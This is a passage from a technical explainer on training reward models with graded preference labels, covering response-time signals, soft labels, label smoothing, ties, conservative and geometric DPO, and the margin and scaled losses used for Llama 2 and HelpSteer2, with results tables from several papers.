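To measure whether reward gaps have the right relative sizes, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It takes many pairs of outputs x and x′ and correlates the true differences in value with the learned ones, ignoring their signs:

PDC = Corr( |u(x) − u(x′)|, |r(x) − r(x′)| ),

where u is the true value and r is the reward model's score. The result is 1 if the learned gaps are proportional to the true ones and 0 if their sizes are unrelated. Doubling every score or adding a constant changes nothing. This differs from calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities, which changes when the scores are rescaled and also rises when the model gets the order wrong. A reward model that ranked every pair backwards could still have a PDC of 1, so the measure has to accompany accuracy.

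PDC doesn't completely separate strength from order. Suppose three outputs have true values of 0, 1 and 5, and a reward model that has learned only their order scores them 0, 1 and 2. Its PDC is 0.69, because the distance from first to last is always longer than either step between neighbours. A PDC above zero therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned how strong the preferences are.

Calculating PDC also requires the true values, which nobody has for real text. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a full dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on smaller parts of it. That would show how quickly a method approaches the Bradley–Terry gaps, but if those gaps mix confidence with strength, the standard would too.

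Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated data, so the true values are known. They generated items with 20 attributes, assigned them values with a random neural network, and simulated both choices and response times, with faster answers for larger differences in value. They divided the comparisons into five groups with different response speeds, to imitate five different raters. They trained the reward model on only 50 comparisons, and the table shows averages over 100 trials.

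| Simulated choices | Accuracy: Bradley–Terry | Accuracy: ResponseRank | PDC: Bradley–Terry | PDC: ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry errors | 76.9% | 80.8% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

ResponseRank matched the full Bradley–Terry result with 61 to 83% of the data, or about 31 to 42 comparisons instead of 50. The gain was smallest in the drift-diffusion case, where response times were the noisiest guide to strength. Grouping comparisons by rater was essential, since ranking those from all the simulated raters together reduced accuracy to between 70% and 73%, below Bradley–Terry. These results show that the method works when response time reflects strength, which the simulation guaranteed.

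### Response time as a signal

Response time is attractive because software can record it without asking raters anything extra. The drift-diffusion model predicts an average decision time of (a/v) × tanh(av), where a is the threshold, v is the difference in value, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table uses a threshold of 1.

| Difference in value | Share choosing the better option | Average decision time |
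|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

As the difference in value rises from 3 to 6, the choices hardly change but the decision time halves. Response time could therefore indicate the strength of a preference beyond the point where nearly everyone makes the same choice. It can also separate caution from value, because the cautious and hasty raters described earlier make identical choices but the cautious one takes four times as long.

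Li and colleagues used this to estimate values. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a. They took three sets of human decisions with recorded times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated further answers from the fitted models. Using choices and times together identified the participant's best option more reliably than using choices alone. Times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Since the simulated answers came from the same model that the method assumes, the test couldn't be used to judge how well the method works when real people don't follow that model.

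The method of Li and colleagues averages repeated answers to the same question, which most preference datasets don't contain. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) introduced a loss that needs only one answer per question and works with neural networks. Their method first estimates the expected response time for each comparison, and small errors in that estimate have little effect on the learned rewards. On real pairs of generated images, it learned rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, though the choices and response times were again simulated, here from the scores of an existing reward model.

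Response time might also help when raters disagree. In the earlier example, A won the vote although B was better on average, because the minority's preference was about three times as strong. The drift-diffusion model predicts that the minority would also answer about three times as fast. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitably weighting each choice by its response time recovers the average preference. This works even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once, provided all raters share the same threshold.

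Echenique and colleagues tested this on real response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and ten units of money later. They compared the direction of their estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Their method reached about 0.998, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but could only be small, because choices alone already gave a score close to 1.

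Choosing between two payments takes little reading. In MultiPref, the recorded time also covered separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and written justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.05 with agreement, or −0.08 when they analysed each rater separately. On RewardBench 2, ordering comparisons by response time did no better than ordering them at random.

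A simpler task might give a better signal, but problems would remain. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text, though image studies often treat it as constant. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest tracking their eye movements to filter out unreliable response times. Without such a filter, a rater who pauses during a comparison would appear to have a very weak preference.

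Even if decision time were measured perfectly, it could reflect how easy a comparison is rather than how strong the preference is. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence builds up faster when the difference in value is larger. But people spot a typo in a moment and may think about two rival diagnoses for minutes, so judging by response time would make the preference for the typo-free answer look stronger than the preference for one diagnosis. Shubatt and Yang's account of what makes a comparison easy suggests the same problem.

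## Graded answers as target probabilities

The simplest way to train a reward model on graded answers is to keep the cross-entropy loss and change only its target, from 1 to a soft label p such as 0.75. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is then σ(Δ) − p, so each training step moves the gap in proportion to p − σ(Δ). The gap grows while the model's predicted probability is below p and shrinks once the prediction is above p. Training stops where σ(Δ) = p, which means at a gap of

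Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Soft label p | Gap where training stops | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 1 (binary) | None | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

A soft label of 0.75 leads to the same gap as the three-to-one vote described earlier. The loss is linear in p, so one soft label of 0.75 gives exactly the average loss of four binary labels that split three to one. If p is correct, a single soft label therefore holds information that would otherwise require many repeated binary labels.

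Small errors in the target probability p matter most when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 widens the reward gap by 1.65, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 does.

### Where the number comes from

If several raters judged the pair, p can be the share who preferred the first output. With four raters, p can take only five values, and a unanimous vote gives p = 1, which again sets no finite reward gap. The label has to be this plain share, unlike the agreement score that Kaufmann and colleagues tried as a soft label.

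With one rater per pair, developers can assign a fixed number to each verbal level. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* for the models behind Apple's writing and summarisation tools. Their raters marked the preferred output as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and the developers turned these answers into targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The corresponding reward gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the gap for "significantly better" is almost five times the gap for "negligibly better".

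The raters' answers don't support the five-to-one ratio. Gunter and colleagues call the targets hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses. The table also treats strength of preference as probability, the mistake illustrated earlier with the typo. A developer could accept this criticism and read the table as a list of desired gaps instead of probabilities, but would then need to justify the ratio separately.

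Gunter and colleagues say their soft labels worked better than the loss used for Llama 2, which subtracts a fixed margin from the reward gap, but they give no figures. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on human ratings of preference strength from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

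| Training data | Base model | Soft labels | Fixed margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.0% | 70.7% |

Soft labels lost in four of the six settings, though with Zephyr on HelpSteer2 they beat all five alternatives. The rankings changed from one base model to another, which suggests that neither set of fixed numbers is reliably better. The comparison doesn't include ordinary binary training, so it can't show whether soft labels improved on it.

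A third source is another model's scores. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates each output from 1 to 10. They took the difference m between two ratings and set

p = σ(γm),

choosing the constant γ by accuracy on held-out data. Training then stops at a gap of exactly γm, so the reward model learns to reproduce the differences between GPT-4's ratings on a new scale. The constant decides how soft the labels are. With γ = 0.5, a difference of one point gives a label of 0.62 and a difference of three gives 0.82. With γ = 2.2, the same differences give 0.90 and 0.999, which is close to binary.

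Kim and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and compared them with ones trained on binary labels. The soft labels raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 63.6% to 65.7% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 73.3% to 74.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one. They also used the reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers to MT-bench, a set of chat questions, and GPT-4 marked the chosen answers out of 10. The binary reward models did slightly better with 16 samples, but with 256 the soft-label ones scored higher, by 5.28 to 5.16 for the smaller model and 7.45 to 7.40 for the larger. A reward model's mistakes are more likely to affect the choice when there are more samples, so this pattern fits the idea that finite targets prevent some exaggerated scores, although the differences are small.

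*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels made a reward model learn less from mislabelled and ambiguous pairs. Soft labels didn't help the model tell similar outputs apart, so the paper added a margin to the loss.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also replaces 1 with a number such as 0.9, but it uses the same number for every pair. It comes from image and text classification, where it is used to prevent overconfident predictions. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO) applies it to preference pairs by setting the target to 1 − ε for every chosen output, with ε usually set to 0.1 or 0.2. These values imply reward gaps of 2.20 and 1.39.

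Smoothing can limit the damage from wrong labels because it keeps the target gap finite for every pair. But it adds no information about any particular pair. The typo and the dangerous diagnosis get the same target, whatever the raters said about them. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that another DPO variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), amounts to giving every pair a soft label of 0.62 and using a different loss.

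Kim and colleagues compared label smoothing with graded targets by training a language model of 7 billion parameters with DPO on UltraFeedback and scoring it on MT-bench. The model scored 7.40 with binary labels. Smoothing, which softens every label equally, lowered the score to 7.12 at both settings of ε. Softening each label according to the pair's rating difference gave 7.53, slightly better than binary labels.

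The gain of 0.13 from soft labels may be within the noise of such experiments. When the team kept binary labels but dropped the 6% of pairs with equal ratings, the score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. That drop is more than three times the gain, and it is hard to see why removing so few pairs would cause it.

### An assumption about the average rater

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the condition that graded answers must meet for this loss to learn the right thing. If each level of the rating scale has a number from 0 to 1, the average number given by randomly drawn raters must equal q, the share of the whole population that prefers output A to output B.

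Suppose q is 0.8. On a binary scale, 80% of raters must answer 1 and the rest 0 to meet the condition. On a three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the condition holds if 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It also holds if 75% say "better", 10% "same" and 15% "worse". Liu and colleagues prove that raters could meet the condition on any scale whose range includes q.

The assumption that raters' errors cancel out is called "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Under this assumption, no single rater has to know q.

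Because the loss is linear in the label, any given reward model has the same expected loss under every scale that meets the condition. With unlimited data, binary and graded labels would therefore produce the same reward model. When the condition holds, the benefit of graded labels is that training takes fewer of them to get close to that model.

### The theorem on finer scales

Liu and colleagues measure that benefit with Rademacher complexity, which describes how easily a class of models can fit noise. Take n labelled pairs and flip a fair coin for each, recording εᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the model in the class whose losses line up best with the coin flips, and average the result over many flips and datasets:

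Rad = E[ max over models h of (1/n) Σ εᵢ × loss(labelᵢ, hᵢ) ],

where hᵢ is the model's prediction for pair i. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because no single model may attain it.) If the class is flexible enough to match almost any pattern of flips, the value is high, and a low training loss says little about performance on new data. A standard result makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by no more than 2 Rad + √(log(1/δ)/n).

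According to the theorem, labels on a finer scale never have higher Rademacher complexity than labels on a coarser one if random rounding can turn the finer labels into the coarser ones without changing their average. For example, a label of 0.75 would become 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise.

The proof relies on each model's loss being linear in the labels. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, its value at an average of inputs is never larger than the average of its values at those inputs. The inequality applies because the finer label is the average of the coarser labels it could have become.

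A weighted coin flip can turn any graded label into a binary one, so every scale that meets the assumption does at least as well as binary labels by this measure. Labels that give the exact value of q do best.

A five-level scale doesn't always give less noisy labels than a three-level one. Suppose again that q is 0.8, and that raters on a five-level scale use only the two ends, with 80% answering 1 and 20% answering 0. They meet the assumption, but their labels are no better than binary ones. Raters on a three-level scale who answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time give less noisy labels. The noise depends on how raters use the middle of the scale, and they may not use the extra levels they are offered.

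The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement is. It shows only that one term in an upper limit on the error falls or stays the same, and the actual error could be well below that limit on either scale.

### Can raters know what others would choose?

Whether the assumption holds depends on what raters mean by their answers. Liu and colleagues note that for binary labels it is the usual assumption of reward modelling. But drawing raters at random from the population guarantees it for binary labels, because q is defined as the share of people who would choose A. The same sampling does not guarantee it for graded labels.

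In the typo example, nearly everyone prefers the corrected text, so q is close to 1. The average answer can be close to 1 only if almost every rater picks the top level, but raters who are thinking about strength of preference will say "slightly better". If that level counts as 0.75, the average is 0.75, and adding raters will not correct the error.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the output, and "slightly worse" means 25% would. This gives the labels a numerical meaning, but it also changes the question from how much better an output is to how many people would prefer it. Raters can answer the original question by reading the two outputs, whereas the new one requires predicting other people's preferences, and a typical rater never learns whether such predictions were right.

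The assumption could fail even if raters forecast perfectly. Suppose every rater knows that 90% of people prefer A, and the scale offers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Everyone picks the nearest level, 1, so the average is 1 instead of 0.9. To average 0.9 using the two nearest levels, 60% of raters would have to pick 1 and 40% would have to pick 0.75, but no rater has a reason to round at random. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, as with Galton's ox, but here everyone makes the same error. A slider would remove most of the rounding error, but the forecasting problem would remain.

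### The experiment with simulated raters

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of about 77,000 preference pairs, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The pairs had only binary labels, so the researchers replaced the raters with an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model, then ranked first on RewardBench. They converted that model's score differences into probabilities and drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from them. The five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

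The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which served as unfamiliar data. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
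| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels barely changed accuracy on familiar data but raised it by about 5 points on RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from adding a third level.

No human gave any of these labels, and the method of drawing them guaranteed that they met the assumption. It also made the graded raters unrealistically accurate. For a pair with a probability of 0.65, the binary label favoured the wrong output 35% of the time. The three-level label was always 0.5 or 1, because the procedure used only the two levels on either side of the true probability. A three- or five-level label could therefore be a tie, but it never favoured the output that the large model scored lower. Real raters with a "same" button still sometimes prefer the wrong output. The absence of such errors may explain much of the large gain from two levels to three.

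The team also chose how noisy the binary labels would be. The large model's scores implied near-certainty on most pairs, so the team divided the score differences by 6.67 before converting them to probabilities. A difference of 4 then gave a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.98. They wanted to imitate human datasets, in which many preferences are weak, and to make about half of the three-level labels ties. Without the division, most binary labels would have been right, and finer labels would have helped less.

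Finally, exact probabilities pass on more of what the large model has learned. Knowledge distillation works this way, training a small model on a larger one's probabilities instead of on hard labels. Liu and colleagues discuss the connection and use their theorem to explain why distillation reduces noise. Part of the gain on RewardBench may have come from copying a model that was already very good at RewardBench. The gain also depended on the choice of loss. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap between the two answers' scores reaches a set size, the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 75.8% with binary labels to 76.6% with five levels.

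### Ties

When a rater calls two outputs equal, the developer can drop the pair, give it a soft label of 0.5, or use a model that predicts ties as a separate result.

Dropping tied pairs is the easiest option, and in practice weak preferences are dropped too. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the rest. This removes labels that are often wrong, but also the evidence that some pairs are close.

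A label of 0.5 keeps that evidence. Its push on the gap is 0.5 − σ(Δ), which draws the two scores together until they are equal. Nothing else in the training code has to change. Forcing raters to choose would produce the same label on average if they picked at random, but it would add noise.

The third option is the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, which adds a number λ, at least 1, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

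P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λe^r(B)).

Output B's chance of winning has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If Δ is A's reward minus B's, A wins with probability σ(Δ − log λ), so λ sets the range of small gaps in which ties are common. With λ = 2 and equal rewards, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.79 for a win by A, 0.06 for a win by B and 0.15 for a tie. With λ = 1, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

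If raters behave this way, labelling ties 0.5 shrinks the learned gaps. In the example where the true gap is 2, the average label is 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.86, and training stops at a gap of 1.83. Liu, Ge and Zhu proved that forced choices cause the same shrinkage, so soft labels remove only the noise that forced choices add.

Liu and colleagues still argue against the Rao–Kupper model because it has an extra number to tune, and a five-level version would need more. They also say that a reward model is meant to score outputs, so unlike a football forecast, it doesn't need to predict how often raters will report a tie. The scoring argument is persuasive when only the order of outputs matters, because mild shrinkage rarely changes the order. The tuning objection is weaker, since a developer can learn these boundary values from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do.

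Liu and colleagues tested what ties contribute by training on 32,768 pairs and varying the share of ties, each labelled 0.5. The labels again came from the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
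| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because a model can then fit the data perfectly by giving every output the same score. When ties make up between 0% and 75% of the labels, the gains on familiar data are small and the results on RewardBench vary without a pattern. Even replacing three quarters of the decisive labels with ties did little harm.

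Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the gaps. With no ties, the loss on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69, so both models did worse, even though they ordered more than 90% of pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The decisive labels never contradicted the large model, so without ties nothing kept the gaps from growing.

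The experiment doesn't show whether it's better to keep or drop ties, because every run had the same number of pairs, so each tie replaced a decisive label. The study didn't test whether a developer with 24,000 decisive pairs and 8,000 ties would get better results by adding the ties than by training on the decisive pairs alone.

### When the language model itself learns from soft labels

So far p has been a target for a reward model. DPO uses the same loss to train the language model directly, with a gap that depends on how far training has moved the model from its starting point:

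h = k × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ].

Here π(A) is the probability the language model now gives output A, π₀(A) is the probability it gave at the start, and k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. With a soft label, this loss is also called conservative DPO, even when each pair has its own p.

Furuta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* that matching p is the right aim for predicting preferences but the wrong one for writing good text. Suppose a language model initially gives output B four times the probability of output A, and 75% of people prefer A. With k = 1, training to match the soft label triples the odds of A, from 1:4 to 3:4. The model now predicts the preference perfectly, but B is still more probable. If the model always returns its most probable output, users will get the answer that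 most of them like less. Training on a binary label would keep raising the odds of A until A overtook B.

The paper demonstrates this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which higher-numbered actions earn more reward and the training data cluster around actions 20 and 70. After training on soft labels with the ordinary loss, the model's most probable action was still in the low-reward cluster, whereas training on binary labels moved the model towards the high-reward cluster.

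Geometric DPO (GDPO) is the proposed remedy. It replaces the probability of the winning output with a weighted geometric average of both, π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p), and does the reverse for the loser. The effect is to multiply the gap by 2p − 1 inside the loss:

loss = −log σ((2p − 1)h).

The three methods push on the gap as follows, leaving out the factor k that they share:

- DPO: 1 − σ(h)
- Conservative DPO: p − σ(h)
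- Geometric DPO: (2p − 1) × (1 − σ((2p − 1)h))

| Gap h | DPO | Conservative, p = 0.55 | Geometric, p = 0.55 | Conservative, p = 0.95 | Geometric, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The conservative and geometric methods agree exactly when the gap is zero, but differ once it has grown. Conservative DPO shrinks a gap that exceeds the one p implies, and does so strongly for ties. Geometric DPO never shrinks a gap and ignores ties completely. It uses p to set how much weight a pair receives, much like the losses that weight each pair by preference strength. It also lacks conservative DPO's finite target, so a weak preference can end with as large a gap as a strong one if training runs long enough.

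Furuta and colleagues tested the methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They computed the soft labels from the probabilities a larger PaLM 2 gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which of two outputs was better. Because most labels on the usual datasets were close to 0.5 or 1, they built new pairs with more labels in between. The table shows how often the larger model rated the trained model's output above one of its own.

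| Task | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful replies | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless replies | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday tasks | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| The same plans, without the strongest labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric DPO produced the best outputs throughout, and conservative DPO produced the worst where middling labels were most common. But conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the larger model would prefer, averaged over plans from several sources. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62% on pairs that included plans by GPT-4. The methods' different rankings on the two tasks support the distinction between predicting and writing, and suggest that the objection is weak against soft labels in a separate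 reward model, whose task is to predict.

Several features of the experiment favour the harder methods. The same model provided the labels and judged the results. The main measure also counted any preference above 50% as a full win, which puts a method that gives little weight to a 55% preference at a disadvantage. When the team averaged the judge's probabilities instead, the scores on the planning task were closer, but conservative DPO was still behind, with 60.3% against 63.9% for DPO and 64.8% for geometric DPO. Each setting had only one training run. On the original pairs the differences were smaller, and when the team trained on helpful and harmless data together, conservative DPO beat DPO on both.

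The penalty may explain more of the results than the labels do. In the example with odds of 1:4, halving k without changing the soft label would multiply the odds of A by nine instead of three, making A the more probable output. Furuta and colleagues tried several penalties for geometric DPO and settled on 0.3 for most tasks, but they took the value for conservative DPO, 0.1, from earlier work on DPO. The simulation is also only a rough guide to these runs, because at k = 0.1 the target for a soft label of 0.75 is a roughly 59,000-fold increase in the odds. That is far more than in the simulation, although the probabilities of whole texts can differ by even more.

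Kim and colleagues published contrary results a month later. They used the loss that Furuta and colleagues had found inadequate, with a separate soft label for each pair, but they tuned the constant γ that sets the size of the target gaps. Their method scored higher than DPO on MT-bench with all three base models they tried. The largest gain came from Reddit data, where they based the soft labels on the difference in users' net votes. With this data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.23, compared with 6.49 with binary labels and 6.84 before preference training. On UltraFeedback, the binary version's gaps rose sharply in a third pass through the data while its MT-bench score fell, whereas the soft-label version kept improving.

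*ADPO* (2025) likewise reports that binary labels make DPO brittle when many labels are wrong. Its method scored almost twice as high as DPO under heavy noise, but it also changes how the loss uses the starting model, so the graded labels may account for only part of the difference.

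## Graded answers as margins or weights

Using a soft label for a strong preference has an odd effect. A target of 0.95 makes training shrink any reward gap above 2.94, even though the rater has just reported a large difference. Two other losses keep the target at 1, as with a binary label, and bring in strength as a separate number m, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If Δ is the reward gap in favour of the preferred output, the two losses are:

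- **Margin loss:** −log σ(Δ − m). Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, introduced it for the reward models behind Meta's chat models.
- **Scaled loss:** −m log σ(Δ). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed it at Nvidia.

Both losses push the gap Δ upward, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(Δ − m) for the margin loss and m(1 − σ(Δ)) for the scaled loss. The table compares these gradients with those from a binary label and a soft label for a "much better" pair.

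| Reward gap Δ | Plain loss | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

At a reward gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses both have gradients about three times as large as the plain loss. At a gap of −3, where the reward model has the pair badly wrong, the margin adds almost nothing to the gradient, while scaling still triples it. At a gap of 4, where the model already ranks the pair correctly with room to spare, the margin loss has a gradient 15 times as large as the plain loss.

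### A wider gap or a heavier vote

The margin loss is the plain loss shifted right by m. It has no threshold, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as requiring a minimum gap. At Δ = m the gradient's magnitude is 0.5, the same as for the plain loss at Δ = 0, and it falls smoothly as Δ grows without ever reaching zero.

Suppose training stops once the gradient of the loss with respect to a pair's reward gap has shrunk to 0.05 in magnitude. The plain loss then leaves a gap of 2.94. A margin of 3 adds 3 to the gap, making it 5.94. Multiplying the loss by 3 instead gives a gap of 4.08, because a weight of m adds only about log m to the gap. The size of a margin therefore matters a great deal. With the scaled loss, only the ratios between the weights for different preference levels matter much, because the usual optimisers largely cancel a change in the overall size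 of the loss.

Wang and colleagues describe the scaled loss as repetition, where a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the dataset. The effect is clearest when raters disagree. The table shows the gap at which four labels on the same pair balance.

| Four labels on one pair | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "A much better", one "B much better" | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
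| Three "A slightly better", one "B much better" | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0 |

In the second row, one strong preference cancels three slight ones under the scaled loss. The margin loss gives A a larger lead than the plain loss, although the only rater with a strong preference chose B. Weighting votes by strength also corrects the earlier example, in which 70% of raters put A ahead by 3 points and 30% put it behind by 10. If each rater votes for the output they value more, A's total weight is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and B's is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so B wins, just as it has the higher average value. This assumes that a point means the same to every rater.

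Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss for a different reason. With a margin of 3, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 gets a push of 0.88, nearly as much as a pair that is wrong by 3. They suggest that such a high loss on correct pairs could lead the model away from correct predictions. A pair's own push always widens its gap in the right direction, so any such harm must come through other pairs, whose scores can change because one network scores every output. The scaled loss pushes 3.5 times as hard on the wrong pair as on the correct one, the same ratio as the plain loss.

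They also expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to rating errors, because raters make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the lowest weight. The drawback is that a mistaken "much better" label is given three times the weight.

### Llama 2's margins

Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two outputs, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

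| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Adding margins raised average accuracy by half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the standard error of an average accuracy is at least 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the differences between them more precise than that, but the average gain could still be due to chance. The gain on the strongest preferences is more convincing, because it was the largest gain with both sets of margins and was bigger with the larger set. Touvron and colleagues argue that these pairs matter most for improving the chat model.

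Large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the weakest preferences. Those pairs had a margin of 0, and therefore the same loss function, in every version. The drop must have come from the other pairs' margins, which changed the network that scores all pairs.

Touvron and colleagues found that the margins also pushed reward scores towards the two extremes, in what they call a "binary split pattern", and that larger margins made the split stronger. They warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. With a weight of β = 1 on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, adding 3 to the gap between two outputs' scores multiplies the odds of the better output by e³, or about 20. That would be desirable only if "significantly better" meant 3 more points of reward, and Meta chose that number without measuring it.

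As Meta collected outputs from progressively better chat models, the share of negligible preferences rose sharply and the share of strong ones fell. Negligible preferences had a margin of 0, which leaves the plain loss unchanged, so the margin had no direct effect on a growing share of pairs.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta removed the margin because its benefit had diminished as the dataset grew, but gave no figures. The benefit may have diminished because a larger dataset contains more conflicting labels on similar pairs and more outputs of intermediate quality, so a reward model can learn the size of the quality gaps without the margin.

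Meta still used graded answers to filter its data, keeping only the top two of the four levels. This filter is equivalent to a scaled loss with m = 1 for those levels and m = 0 for the bottom two.

The filter would also have removed most of the differences between margins along with the weak preferences. On the two remaining levels, Llama 2's large margins would have been 3 and 2. Llama 3 is therefore poor evidence about whether margins help when developers keep all four levels.

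### How Nvidia collected HelpSteer2-Preference

HelpSteer2-Preference offers a closer look at graded labels because Nvidia published the data. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses. They first rated each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose one of seven options: slightly better, better or much better in either direction, or "neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and to make raters look harder for small differences.

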